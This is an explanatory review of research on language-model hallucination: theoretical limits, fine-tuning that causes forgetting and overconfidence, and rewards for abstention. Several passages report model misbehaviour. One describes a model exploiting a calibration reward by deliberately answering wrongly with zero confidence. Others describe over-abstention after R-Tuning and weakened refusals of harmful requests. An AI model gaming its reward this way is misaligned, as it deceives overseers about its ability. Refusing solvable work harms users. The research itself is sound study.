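The obstacle also does not apply to any finite set of questions, since a program could in principle store all the answers in a table. A car's camera has a finite number of pixels, each with a finite number of possible values, so it can produce only finitely many images. Nobody could build a table with an entry for every image, but the difficulty is its size rather than a limit on what computers can calculate.

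### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, strengthen the computability result by constructing a single ground truth on which every computable model makes infinitely many errors. But they also prove that, with enough good training data, the probability of meeting one of these errors can be made arbitrarily small.

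The two results are compatible because an infinite set can have a very small probability. Suppose half of the prompts users send are one character long, a quarter are two characters long, an eighth are three, and so on. Infinitely many prompts are longer than 20 characters, but together they make up only about one in a million of those sent, so a model that failed on all of them and no others would rarely fail in use.

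The proof relies on a program that simply memorizes its training examples. It returns the stored answer to any prompt it has seen and an empty reply to any other. With enough examples, it has seen nearly all the prompts that users are likely to send. (If an empty reply counts as abstention, this program never makes a false statement at all.)

Memorization needs a huge amount of data. With an alphabet of 27 symbols, there are more than 10²⁸ possible 20-character prompts. Suzuki and colleagues show that no method can avoid this exponential growth without stronger assumptions about the task. Real models do much better by exploiting patterns in language, but the theorem doesn't quantify the improvement. It also assumes that every training answer is acceptable and that prompts in use come from the same distribution as training prompts. Moving a car from a dry city to a snowy one violates the second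 assumption.

The result is a good argument against the claim that computability theory makes hallucination a practical problem, but it is much weaker evidence that developers can achieve a very low error rate with the data they have.

### Being right and covering everything

Other research examines whether a model can avoid false outputs while still being able to produce all the true ones. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) studies this as a game. An adversary secretly picks a language (any infinite set of strings) from a known list of candidates and reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, the algorithm must produce a new string from the same language, without being told whether it succeeded. The paper proves that for every countable list of candidates, some algorithm eventually stops making mistakes.

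An algorithm may avoid errors by giving only answers that are certain to be valid. Suppose the candidate languages are the set of all integers and, for every starting integer, the set of integers from there upwards. An algorithm that always names a number larger than any it has seen will never be wrong. But if the smallest example so far is −3, it cannot tell whether −4 is in the language. Naming −4 risks an error, and never going below −3 misses infinitely many valid numbers if the language is all the integers. If the adversary then reveals −4, the same problem arises with −5.

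In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved that, for most interesting collections of candidate languages, no model that generates text piece by piece can eventually produce every unseen valid string and no invalid ones. Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju later found a collection for which no generator of any kind can do this.

Kalavasis and colleagues also found that hallucination can be avoided by supplying negative examples, which are strings labelled as not belonging to the language. An algorithm can then discard each candidate language that an example contradicts. No positive example contradicts "all integers", but labelling −4 as invalid rules it out. They suggest that human feedback after pretraining can supply such negative examples, which gives a theoretical reason to expect fine-tuning to help. Real feedback covers only a limited number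 of outputs, though, and some of it is wrong.

The impossibility result also sets a very high standard, since it requires the model to cover every valid string. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025), by Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei, instead measures what fraction of the language an algorithm covers. Kleinberg and Wei have since shown that, for any countable list of languages, an algorithm can eventually avoid all errors and still cover half the language on average. Half is the best possible guarantee because the algorithm is not allowed to repeat the adversary's examples, which can make up the other half.

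An average can hide large gaps. If you remove 11 consecutive whole numbers starting at 1,024, 21 starting at about a million, and ever longer stretches further on, the gaps grow without limit, but the fraction of numbers missing shrinks towards zero. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) proves that for some collections of languages, every algorithm that eventually avoids errors must leave arbitrarily large regions of the language thinly covered.

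Other work from 2026 covers algorithms that may keep making occasional errors. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) adds a requirement to produce the more important strings promptly. That requirement makes error-free generation with good coverage impossible in general, but an algorithm that makes rare errors can still achieve useful coverage.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) comes closest to proving a minimum error rate. For any rate above zero, say 5%, the paper constructs a collection of languages for which that is the lowest error rate any algorithm can achieve. These collections are uncountable, meaning no list, even an infinite one, could contain all their languages. The languages that computer programs can recognize form a countable collection, so the minimum doesn't apply to them. Nobody has shown that the real world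 resembles the uncountable cases.

### Do small errors add up?

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made his argument in talks in 2023. If each token (a word or piece of a word) has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and the answer is *n* tokens long, then

P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

With *e* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, this is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 5,000 tokens it is under 1%. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix the problem.

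The arithmetic is right, but the formula assumes that the risk of error is the same at every step, whatever came before. Errors often cluster in answers where the model lacks a fact or misunderstands the question. Suppose one answer in ten contains ten errors and the other nine contain none. The average is still one error per 1,000 tokens, but 90% of the answers are correct rather than 37%.

The formula also assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. A reasoning model can correct a mistake in its working before giving a final answer. If it has a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each step, and a 10% chance of recovering at each step after that, it will be on track about 99% of the time, however long it continues. But it can also leave the mistake uncorrected and base later steps on it, so the chance of recovery has to be measured.

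Driving includes errors that can be corrected and errors that cannot. A car that drifts a few centimetres from the middle of its lane can steer back, but it cannot undo a collision. LeCun's formula is a reasonable model for the second kind. For a 99% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without such an error, the chance of one at each step, *e*, must be about 0.00001. The formula does not show that such a low rate is impossible.

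Some evidence suggests that vehicles can tolerate brief false outputs. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tested hallucinations introduced at different probabilities. At 1% and 5%, the odds of an accident did not differ significantly from the baseline, while at 50% they were about 8.5 times as high. Permanent hallucinations raised the odds by a factor of 3.9 and intermittent ones by 2.3, which fits the idea that a vehicle can recover between errors. But a test like this could easily miss a small increase in risk that would matter over millions of kilometres.

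### Never zero, or never low enough?

The theorems rule out a model that is perfect over all possible inputs and all possible truths, but they don't show that the error rate can never be low enough for driving. A car on a given road network faces a much narrower task. The computability theorem is consistent with an error in one decision out of ten or one out of a billion. The actual rate depends on the model, its sensors, its training data and how closely the roads resemble that data.

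The conflict over coverage is also milder for driving than for conversation, because a car needs only one safe path at each moment, not all of them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their positive result to a game in which the adversary also sets a prompt at each step and the algorithm must continue it correctly. If the prompt is a traffic scene and the continuation is a path, this is fairly close to what a driving model does. However, their result guarantees only that the mistakes will eventually stop, with no general limit on how many happen first.

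When a chatbot abstains, its user loses a little time, but a car at 108 km/h keeps travelling 30 metres every second while its model abstains. The car can slow down, hand control to a person or pull over, but a person needs time to take over, and stopping in a live lane may itself cause a crash. Even rare abstentions would soon become a nuisance. A model that made ten decisions a second and abstained on one in 10,000 would abstain about every 17 minutes.

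## When does fine-tuning make hallucination worse?

Fine-tuning a general model for a particular job often makes it more accurate at that job, but it can also damage abilities the model already had. The best-studied case is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on facts the model had not already learned, which can make it give wrong answers to questions it used to get right.

### New facts at the expense of old ones

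AI researchers had long suspected that training a model to state facts it doesn't know teaches it to make things up. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, using short questions such as where a place is or who founded an organization. To find out what the model already knew, they asked it each question using ten prompts with different worked examples. For each prompt, they took the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right.

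They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions. It learned the known facts quickly and the unknown ones slowly. Accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data. If training stopped then, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and they did almost no harm. After 50 passes, it had memorized all the facts, and the more unknown facts the mixture contained, the lower its test accuracy was. Because the model answered every question, any drop in accuracy meant an equal rise in wrong answers.

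A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3·*K* − 8.3·*U*

Here *K* and *U* are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a fraction of the training set. For a set that is half known and half unknown, the formula gives about 40.6% if the model learns only the known half and 36.4% if it learns both. After 50 passes through a training set of only unknown facts, the model correctly answered 55.8% of the questions it had reliably got right before fine-tuning, compared with 95.6% when training stopped early.

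The harm also spread to types of question that were not in the training data. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model was probably learning to give answers that were not based on what it knew. But they tested only one model, and a later study suggests a different cause for much of the damage.

### What the 2026 experiment measured

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on newer models and looked for ways to prevent the harm. They count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. An invented opening date for a library the model never knew about doesn't count. Their results therefore concern forgetting, which is only one source of hallucination.

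The researchers used two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights, and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The questions asked for the country a place is in, a country's capital, or the language or country of origin of a creative work. Each model attempted every question under 20 prompts. The researchers classed a fact as known if the model was right every time and unknown if it was never right, and dropped the rest. They trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and kept other known facts out of training to test for forgetting.

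In the first pass or two, the smallest model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93%. It then began to learn the new facts, and held-out accuracy fell to 78%. When the researchers left out the new facts, held-out accuracy stayed near 96%, which is good evidence that the new facts caused the drop. The two larger models ended 11 or 12 points lower with the new facts than without them.

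Accuracy fell more on less secure knowledge. On facts that the smallest model had got right under some prompts but not others, it fell from about 64% to 43%.

### Selective freezing and self-distillation

One remedy is to freeze part of the network, leaving its weights unchanged during fine-tuning. A language model's attention layers move information between words, while its feed-forward layers process each word separately and seem to store much of its factual knowledge. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers, the smallest model learned the format but only 1% of the new facts. Held-out accuracy was 93.1%, compared with 78.0% under ordinary supervised fine-tuning. However, the researchers write in an appendix that training all the attention weights was not enough to prevent forgetting, and that training only one component of them was. This contradicts their table and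 makes the result less certain.

Freezing is no use if the model has to learn the new facts. For that, they used self-distillation, in which an earlier copy of the model acts as its teacher. They first trained the model on known facts for one pass, so that it learned the format, and saved a copy. They then trained it on the full set with an extra term in the loss:

loss = L_task + λ · L_distill

L_task is the same cross-entropy loss as in pretraining. L_distill is high when the model's probabilities for the next token differ from those of the saved copy. λ, which was 1 in the main experiment, sets the weight of L_distill. The model can still learn that a new place is in Greece, but a wider shift in its predictions raises the loss. The method doesn't require a list of the old facts, because it compares the model's predictions with the saved copy's on the training examples.

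With self-distillation, held-out accuracy ended about 2 points below its peak, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Methods that restricted changes to the weights helped much less. The best of these was LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

| Training method (Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion weights) | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
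|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| LoRA, best setting | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Ordinary SFT without the new facts | none | 95.8% |

Real fine-tuning data is rarely a list of facts, so Kaplan and colleagues also used 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses. Ordinary SFT raised factual accuracy from 82% to a peak of 87%, then lowered it to 79.5%, a net loss of only 2.6 points. Accuracy ended 7.4 points below its peak with ordinary SFT, 1.7 points below with self-distillation and 0.9 points below with attention-only training. The test had just 229 questions, so these falls from the peak amount to about 17, 4 and 2 questions, and the difference between the two remedies means little.

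### Why a new place can displace Milan

A model might forget facts because it has run out of capacity to store them, or because it has learned to answer whether or not it has the relevant information. Under either explanation, the name of a new place should have little effect on forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by inventing places and assigning each to a country. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee.

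The model learned the invented places perfectly, whether they had realistic names or random identifiers. With a million invented places, realistic names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, while random identifiers reduced it by no more than about 4. The researchers also made hybrids by replacing one or two pieces of a name with pieces of an identifier. With 10,000 places, the losses were 2.1 points for identifiers, 3.8 and 7.2 for the hybrids, and 10.3 for realistic names. The model forgot more when the original model's internal representations of the invented names were closer to those of real cities.

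This suggests that new facts interfere with similar old ones. In the researchers' mathematical account, the model represents each place by a vector of numbers, its key, and uses the key to retrieve a country. When training links Bergadena to Greece, the score of Greece as the answer for Milan changes by roughly

change = (push towards Greece) × (overlap between the keys of Bergadena and Milan)

If the overlap is large, training also shifts the model's answer for Milan towards Greece. Once Greece's score passes Italy's, the model gets Milan's country wrong. The effects of many new facts partly cancel, so the typical disturbance to an old fact is proportional to their typical overlap with it times the square root of their number. With the same typical overlap, a hundred times as many new facts would disturb an old one about ten times as much.

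The account explains why name-like names cause more forgetting than identifiers, but not how much more. The average similarity to real cities was 0.45 for identifiers and 0.71 for name-like names. With these figures, the formula predicts that a million identifiers would disturb an old fact about six times as much as 10,000 name-like names. In the experiment, the identifiers caused less than half as much forgetting as the name-like names. The measured similarities may not be the right overlaps to use, and Kaplan and colleagues describe the account as qualitative.

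*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that after a model learns new facts, the names it learned as answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

Fine-tuning could cause interference and also teach a model to guess. The guessing would appear mainly on questions the model could never answer, and the 2026 experiment does not count wrong answers to those as hallucinations. Kang and colleagues found in 2024 that a fine-tuned model's responses to unfamiliar questions imitate the responses in its training data to questions about facts it didn't know. If those responses were all confident answers, the model will probably give a confident answer about the library too.

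### Reinforcement learning and overconfidence

A model can become more accurate while its confidence becomes less informative. The best-known example is GPT-4, whose calibration got worse after RL. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. In 2023, OpenAI found that this error rose from 0.007 to 0.074 for GPT-4.

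Later work suggests that the kind of training matters. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The pretrained version and a version with SFT were better calibrated than one that had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. The likely reason is that pretraining and SFT reward accurate probabilities in a way that DPO doesn't. In pretraining and SFT, if an answer is right 70% of the time, the average loss is lowest when the model gives it a probability of 0.7.

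The same problem affects reasoning models, which developers often train with RL on questions whose answers a program can check. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B this way and tested it on competition mathematics. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its calibration error, counting only overconfidence, rose from 0.312 to 0.362, so the training made an already badly overconfident model somewhat more overconfident.

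Training maximizes the total probability of correct responses, which pushes the model toward 100%. Near-certainty is reasonable on a question the model has learned to solve, but it can carry over to similar questions that the model gets wrong. The objective gives no credit for justified doubt, but Ma and colleagues go too far when they also claim that the best possible score requires putting all the probability on a single response. Any mixture of correct responses scores equally well.

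Overconfidence undermines any system that abstains below a confidence threshold. If a model reports an average confidence of 98%, a threshold of 95% will probably let most of its wrong answers through. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) concludes that rewarding a model for correctness does not calibrate its confidence, and that calibration must be trained separately.

Fine-tuning designed to improve calibration can work. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it reduced calibration error from 0.195 after DPO to 0.024. Ma and colleagues separately rewarded the answer and the model's stated confidence. Averaged over five sets of mathematics problems, this reduced calibration error from 0.435 in the original model to 0.128, with about the same accuracy as ordinary RL. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also reports improving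 both calibration and accuracy in two smaller models.

However, good calibration alone does not make a model reliable. In the 2025 study, a model trained only to reduce its calibration error got that error almost to zero, but its accuracy was 25%, close to random guessing.

### Rewarding an answer to every question

*RL-ARC* (2026) describes the standard reward for training reasoning models as 1 if the answer matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" therefore earns the same as a wrong answer. The benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticized also score the two equally, but a training reward directly changes the model's weights.

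Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method in Ma's experiment, shows the effect clearly. The model answers each question several times, and the program compares the reward *r* for each response with the group's mean *m* and standard deviation σ:

advantage = (*r* − *m*) ÷ σ

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model responds to a question eight times, with one lucky guess that earns a reward of 1, and six wrong guesses and one "I don't know" that each earn 0. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The lucky guess has an advantage of about +2.65, while the abstention and the wrong guesses each have about −0.38. Training therefore discourages the abstention as strongly as a wrong answer. If all eight responses earn 0, the model learns nothing from the rewards, so even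 a question it cannot answer does not teach it to abstain.

This shows what the reward encourages, but not how much less often real models abstain as a result. Developers combine several kinds of training and can choose rewards that favour abstention. Kalai and colleagues note that RL from human feedback and DPO have reduced some hallucinations, including common misconceptions.

### A side effect on harmful requests

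Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, which is different from abstaining for lack of knowledge. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, found that making a model more truthful by suppressing hallucination can also make it more likely to comply with harmful requests.

Hallucination and refusal seem to depend partly on the same components of the network, so a change aimed at one affects the other. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals too. Most of the evidence comes from one model with 8 billion weights, so the effect may differ in larger ones. When Mahmoud and colleagues prevented fine-tuning from changing the refusal-related features, the model largely kept its refusals, which suggests the conflict is avoidable.

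### Fine-tuning a general model for a narrow domain

Suppose a company that makes lifts fine-tunes a general model on its service manuals so that it can advise technicians. The manuals contain thousands of facts the model has never seen, and the company should first decide whether the model needs to memorize them. If the model only needs to learn how to respond, the company can stop training early or remove the unknown facts. Gekhman and colleagues found that removing unknown facts barely reduced accuracy, and they report that Meta took account of such findings when it fine-tuned Llama 3. However, sorting known facts from unknown ones takes a lot of computation. They needed more than 15 million model runs to sort only short questions, whereas manuals consist of long passages.

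Limiting the training data to the facts the model knows best would be a mistake. PaLM 2-S scored 40.5% after training on those facts alone, but 43.6% after training on facts it knew less reliably. In the 2026 experiment, training only on the best-known facts reduced accuracy on weakly known ones from about 16% to 4 or 5%.

Another option is to keep the questions about unknown facts but change their answers to "I don't know". When Gekhman and colleagues did this with a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Per 100 questions, it gave about 36 right answers and 22 wrong ones, and abstained on 41. Without the change, it gave 43 right answers and 57 wrong ones. The company would lose about 7 right answers to avoid about 35 wrong ones, which is probably worthwhile when a technician might act on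 the advice.

If the model must memorize the manuals, self-distillation has the best evidence, although the tests covered only models with up to 8 billion weights. Retrieval would avoid the problem by leaving the weights unchanged. The interference results also suggest checking for damage after training on new parts whose names resemble those of older parts, since these may be more likely to disrupt the model's existing knowledge than parts identified by random codes.

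Testing the model only on lift repair could easily miss the harm, because its scores on the new material may rise while its older knowledge deteriorates. The company should therefore retest the model on questions it answered correctly before fine-tuning, including some from outside the manuals. It should also measure calibration again and check that the model still refuses harmful requests.

The same precautions make sense for a developer who fine-tunes a general model on driving data, although these experiments used text and cannot show how much damage driving data would do. If a car slows down whenever its model's confidence falls below 95%, the developer should set that threshold again after fine-tuning. Otherwise, a model that has become overconfident could keep the car at full speed where it used to slow down.

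## How far can fine-tuning reduce hallucination?

Developers can also fine-tune a model to hallucinate less. They can train it on examples of saying "I don't know", train it to prefer more factual answers, reward it for abstaining instead of answering wrongly, or reward it for stating its confidence accurately. In experiments on small models, the best of these methods removed more than half of the wrong answers to factual questions, mostly by getting the model to abstain instead. These methods were much less effective against errors that a model makes with high confidence.

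### Examples of "I don't know"

The simplest method is to use supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to answer "I don't know" to questions it cannot answer, as Gekhman and colleagues did. R-Tuning is a well-known version from 2024.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried a form of R-Tuning in which they sampled 256 responses to each training question and relabelled the question if all were wrong. They then tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of factual questions, with no documents to consult. Its wrong answers fell from 61% to 11%, but its right answers also fell, from 23% to 10%.

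The losses can be much larger on questions unlike those in training. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) applied R-Tuning to Meta's Llama 3 8B using ParaRel, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions. The share of new ParaRel questions the model answered correctly fell from 49% to 41%. Its share of correct answers fell from 68% to 26% on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, and from 65% to 15% on science exam questions. Wei and colleagues saw a more extreme case with GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. Their model had solved 83% of the problems before R-Tuning on factual questions, but abstained on 91% of them afterward.

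The labels may cause this. They mark the questions the model could not answer before training, but they don't show it how to recognize such questions. It may therefore learn to avoid whole types of question instead of only the particular questions it is uncertain about.

### Pairs of better and worse answers

Direct preference optimization (DPO) can also target hallucination if the developer marks the more factual response in each pair as better. Wei and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, this time with retrieved web pages to consult, and it helped only a little. Averaged over the four question sets, wrong answers fell from 54% to 51% and right answers rose from 38% to 41%. The researchers attribute the small gain to the fixed set of pairs, which cannot adapt as the model changes. When they made new pairs after each round of training, wrong answers fell to 32% by the third round but rose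 again to 43% in the fourth.

*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested another DPO method on two models. The method raised the share of right answers by about 2 and 5 percentage points but did not reduce the share of wrong ones. Both teams were comparing DPO with their own RL methods, so they may have put less effort into tuning DPO.

### One step of TruthRL

Wei and colleagues' TruthRL method uses GRPO with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

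Suppose again that the model responds to a question eight times, with one lucky guess, six wrong guesses and one "I don't know". A second language model checks the responses against the reference answer, and the program assigns the rewards. Their mean is −0.625 and their standard deviation is about 0.70, which gives these advantages:

| Response | Number | Reward | Advantage in TruthRL | Advantage if abstaining counts as wrong |
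|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1 | +2.33 | +2.65 |
| "I don't know" | 1 | 0 | +0.90 | −0.38 |
| Wrong | 6 | −1 | −0.54 | −0.38 |

To finish the step for this question, the program adjusts the weights to make the right answer and the abstention more likely and the six wrong answers less likely. A cap on the size of each update and a penalty for moving too far from the original model keep the change small.

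Abstaining always earns 0, but its advantage depends on the other answers in the group. With five right answers, two wrong ones and one abstention, the mean reward is +0.375 and the abstention's advantage is about −0.44, so training discourages it. With seven wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention's advantage is +2.65, so training encourages it. If abstaining counted as wrong, the model would learn nothing from that second group.

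### How large should the penalty be?

TruthRL encourages abstention when wrong answers outnumber right ones, which amounts to a confidence threshold, or bar, of 50%. A different penalty sets a different bar. Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is between 0 and 1. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

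*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying this by 1 − *t*, which is positive, gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when *p* is greater than *t*. TruthRL's penalty of 1 corresponds to *t* = 0.5. A threshold of 90% requires a penalty of 9, 99% requires 99, and 99.9% requires 999.

This is the rule behind Kalai and colleagues' proposal that benchmarks should state a penalty for errors. The penalty makes abstaining the better choice when the model's chance of being right is below the threshold, but it doesn't provide an estimate of that chance.

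Training with a very large penalty is also harder than the formula suggests. If a group contains only right and wrong answers, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty, so a penalty of 99 produces the same advantages as a penalty of 1. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, describe a similar problem in their own version of RL, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In both cases, the size of the penalty matters only in groups where the model abstains at least once, so raising it has little effect on a model that almost never abstains.

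Grading errors also limit what fine-tuning can achieve. If the grader wrongly rejects 2% of right answers, even a model that is always right appears to be right only 98% of the time, and a penalty of 99 would train it never to answer. TruthRL's penalty is much milder, but when Wei and colleagues replaced its language model grader with a simple rule-based check, the trained model abstained on nearly everything and gave practically no right answers.

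### How many errors TruthRL removed

Wei and colleagues trained models on only one set of factual questions, CRAG, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved web pages.

| Test questions | Wrong before | Wrong after | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG (same type as in training) | 43.5% | 19.4% | 48.8% | 56.6% |
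| Natural Questions | 50.7% | 24.9% | 44.9% | 53.7% |
| HotpotQA | 49.0% | 14.9% | 44.6% | 52.3% |
| MuSiQue | 73.0% | 15.9% | 12.5% | 15.0% |

Right answers increased too, probably because the model got better at using the web pages. The fairer comparison is with the same RL method when abstaining counted as wrong, which gave 60.3% right answers and 39.5% wrong ones on CRAG. The reward for abstention therefore reduced wrong answers by about 20 per hundred questions and right answers by about 4.

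Without web pages, wrong answers fell on average from 53% to 21% for Llama and from 61% to 13% for Qwen2.5-7B. Right answers also fell, by 1 percentage point for Llama and 4 for Qwen. The effect was worst on harder questions, such as those in MuSiQue, where Qwen's right answers fell from 7.9% to 3.6%.

The improvement carried over to mathematics. On GSM8K, where R-Tuning had made the model abstain on nearly every question, TruthRL reduced wrong answers from 16.3% to 12.7% and slightly increased correct answers. This is good evidence that the model learned something more general than which CRAG questions to avoid.

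The error rate remains high after fine-tuning. On CRAG, about a quarter of the answers the trained Llama model gave were wrong. Wei and colleagues tried six models with between 3 and 70 billion weights, and after training, all six answered between 16% and 22% of CRAG questions wrongly. The largest, Llama 3.3 70B, gained least because it made fewer errors to begin with. Across the four question sets, its wrong answers fell from 28.6% to 21.0%, while its right answers stayed at about 51%.

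### Changing the reward for abstention

Another way to move the bar is to change the score for abstaining. If right answers score 1, wrong answers score −1 and abstaining scores *a*, answering has the higher expected score when 2*p* − 1 is greater than *a*, so the bar is (1 + *a*)/2. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, January 2026) tested several values of *a* on two small models, IBM's Granite 3.3 with 2 billion weights and Alibaba's Qwen 3 with 4 billion.

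They trained the models on about 8,000 examples. The medical questions came from entrance exams and had four possible answers, to which the researchers added "I don't know". Each cell below gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Reward for abstaining | Bar | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | none | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
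| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

With the highest reward, Qwen gave 17 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions, but also 17 fewer right ones. Granite stopped answering altogether. A model that could accurately estimate its chances would still have answered the questions it was more than 65% likely to get right, so Granite seems to have learned only that abstaining was safe. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

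On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite almost never abstained before training. RL with a reward of −0.25 did not change that, though right answers rose from 46% to 66%. To make the model abstain, Jha and colleagues first used SFT on data in which they had changed a random 30% of the answers to "I don't know", then applied RL with a reward of −0.5. Over both steps, wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, but right answers also fell, from 46% to 35%. They report no test on data unlike the training set.

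Wei and colleagues also varied the reward and found a gentler tradeoff. With Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 reduced wrong answers from 19.4% to 15.8% and right answers from 56.6% to 50.5%. The model lost about 1.7 right answers for each wrong answer removed.

### Rewards that depend on confidence

TruthRL gives a wild guess and a confident error the same reward of −1. CalibraRL, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in October 2026, takes confidence into account. It measures confidence, *c*, as the average probability that the model gave to the tokens in its answer. The rewards are

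right answer: 1 − ½(1 − *c*)²

wrong answer: −1 − ½*c*²

abstention: *q* − ½

Here *q* is the probability, estimated from the other responses in the group, that the model would be right less than half the time if it answered this question. With one right answer and six wrong ones among them, *q* is about 0.96 and abstaining scores about 0.46. With six right and one wrong, abstaining scores about −0.46. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores about −1.41, compared with −1.08 at 40%.

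Zhang and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B with three question sets, supplying five Wikipedia passages with each question. Without TruthRL or CalibraRL training, Llama averaged 33 right and 31 wrong answers per hundred questions, and Qwen averaged 39 and 35. Llama averaged 42 right and 20 wrong with TruthRL, and 36 and 14 with CalibraRL, so CalibraRL did little more than trade right answers for fewer wrong ones. CalibraRL's result was clearly better for Qwen, which averaged 40 right and 19 wrong, compared with 38 and 23 with TruthRL.

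Results on unfamiliar data were mixed. The researchers trained Llama on one question set at a time and tested it on the other two. When they trained it on Natural Questions or HotpotQA, it gave more right answers than wrong ones on both of the other sets. When they trained it on TriviaQA, it gave more right answers than wrong ones on Natural Questions but slightly more wrong answers than right ones on HotpotQA.

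CalibraRL reduced average calibration error by 31%, but the gap between confidence and accuracy after training still ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, depending on the model and question set. That gap is too large to use the confidence figure directly to enforce a 99% threshold.

### Rewarding the stated confidence

A model can also state its confidence, for example by ending an answer with "80%". Tan, Lin and colleagues (July 2026) compared ways of rewarding this in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They used three models with about 2 to 4 billion weights and gave them mathematics problems and questions about supplied texts.

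One reward that works is 1 − (1 − *c*)² for a right answer and −*c*² for a wrong one, where *c* is now the stated confidence. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected reward is highest when it states *c* = *p*, and that reward is *p*², which increases with *p*. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that likelihood as its confidence.

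If training rewards calibration but not right answers, the model can get a perfect calibration score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating a confidence of zero. When Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B this way, its accuracy fell almost to zero on every dataset.

The loophole can also affect only the hard questions. If the calibration penalty is twice as large, the expected reward for an honest answer is *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is below 0.5. The model then does better by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. On questions with some of the source texts removed, a reward for correctness alone gave accuracy of 63% on easy questions, 43% on medium ones and 21% on hard ones. Adding the larger calibration penalty reduced these to 53%, 23% and 10%, while the smaller penalty left them almost unchanged at 63%, 42% and 20%.

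Even the successful version does not remove wrong answers by itself, because the model still answers every question. The developer gets a more useful confidence figure but still needs a separate rule for which answers to withhold. The study's main results also do not show whether the calibration holds for types of questions that were not in the training data.

Some rewards in the study penalize overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence. Models trained with them generally became less overconfident, which would be useful where a confident error is dangerous. But the most uneven of these rewards also reduced Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy on the easiest problems in one mathematics dataset from 53% to 33%.

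### Training the model or training a checker

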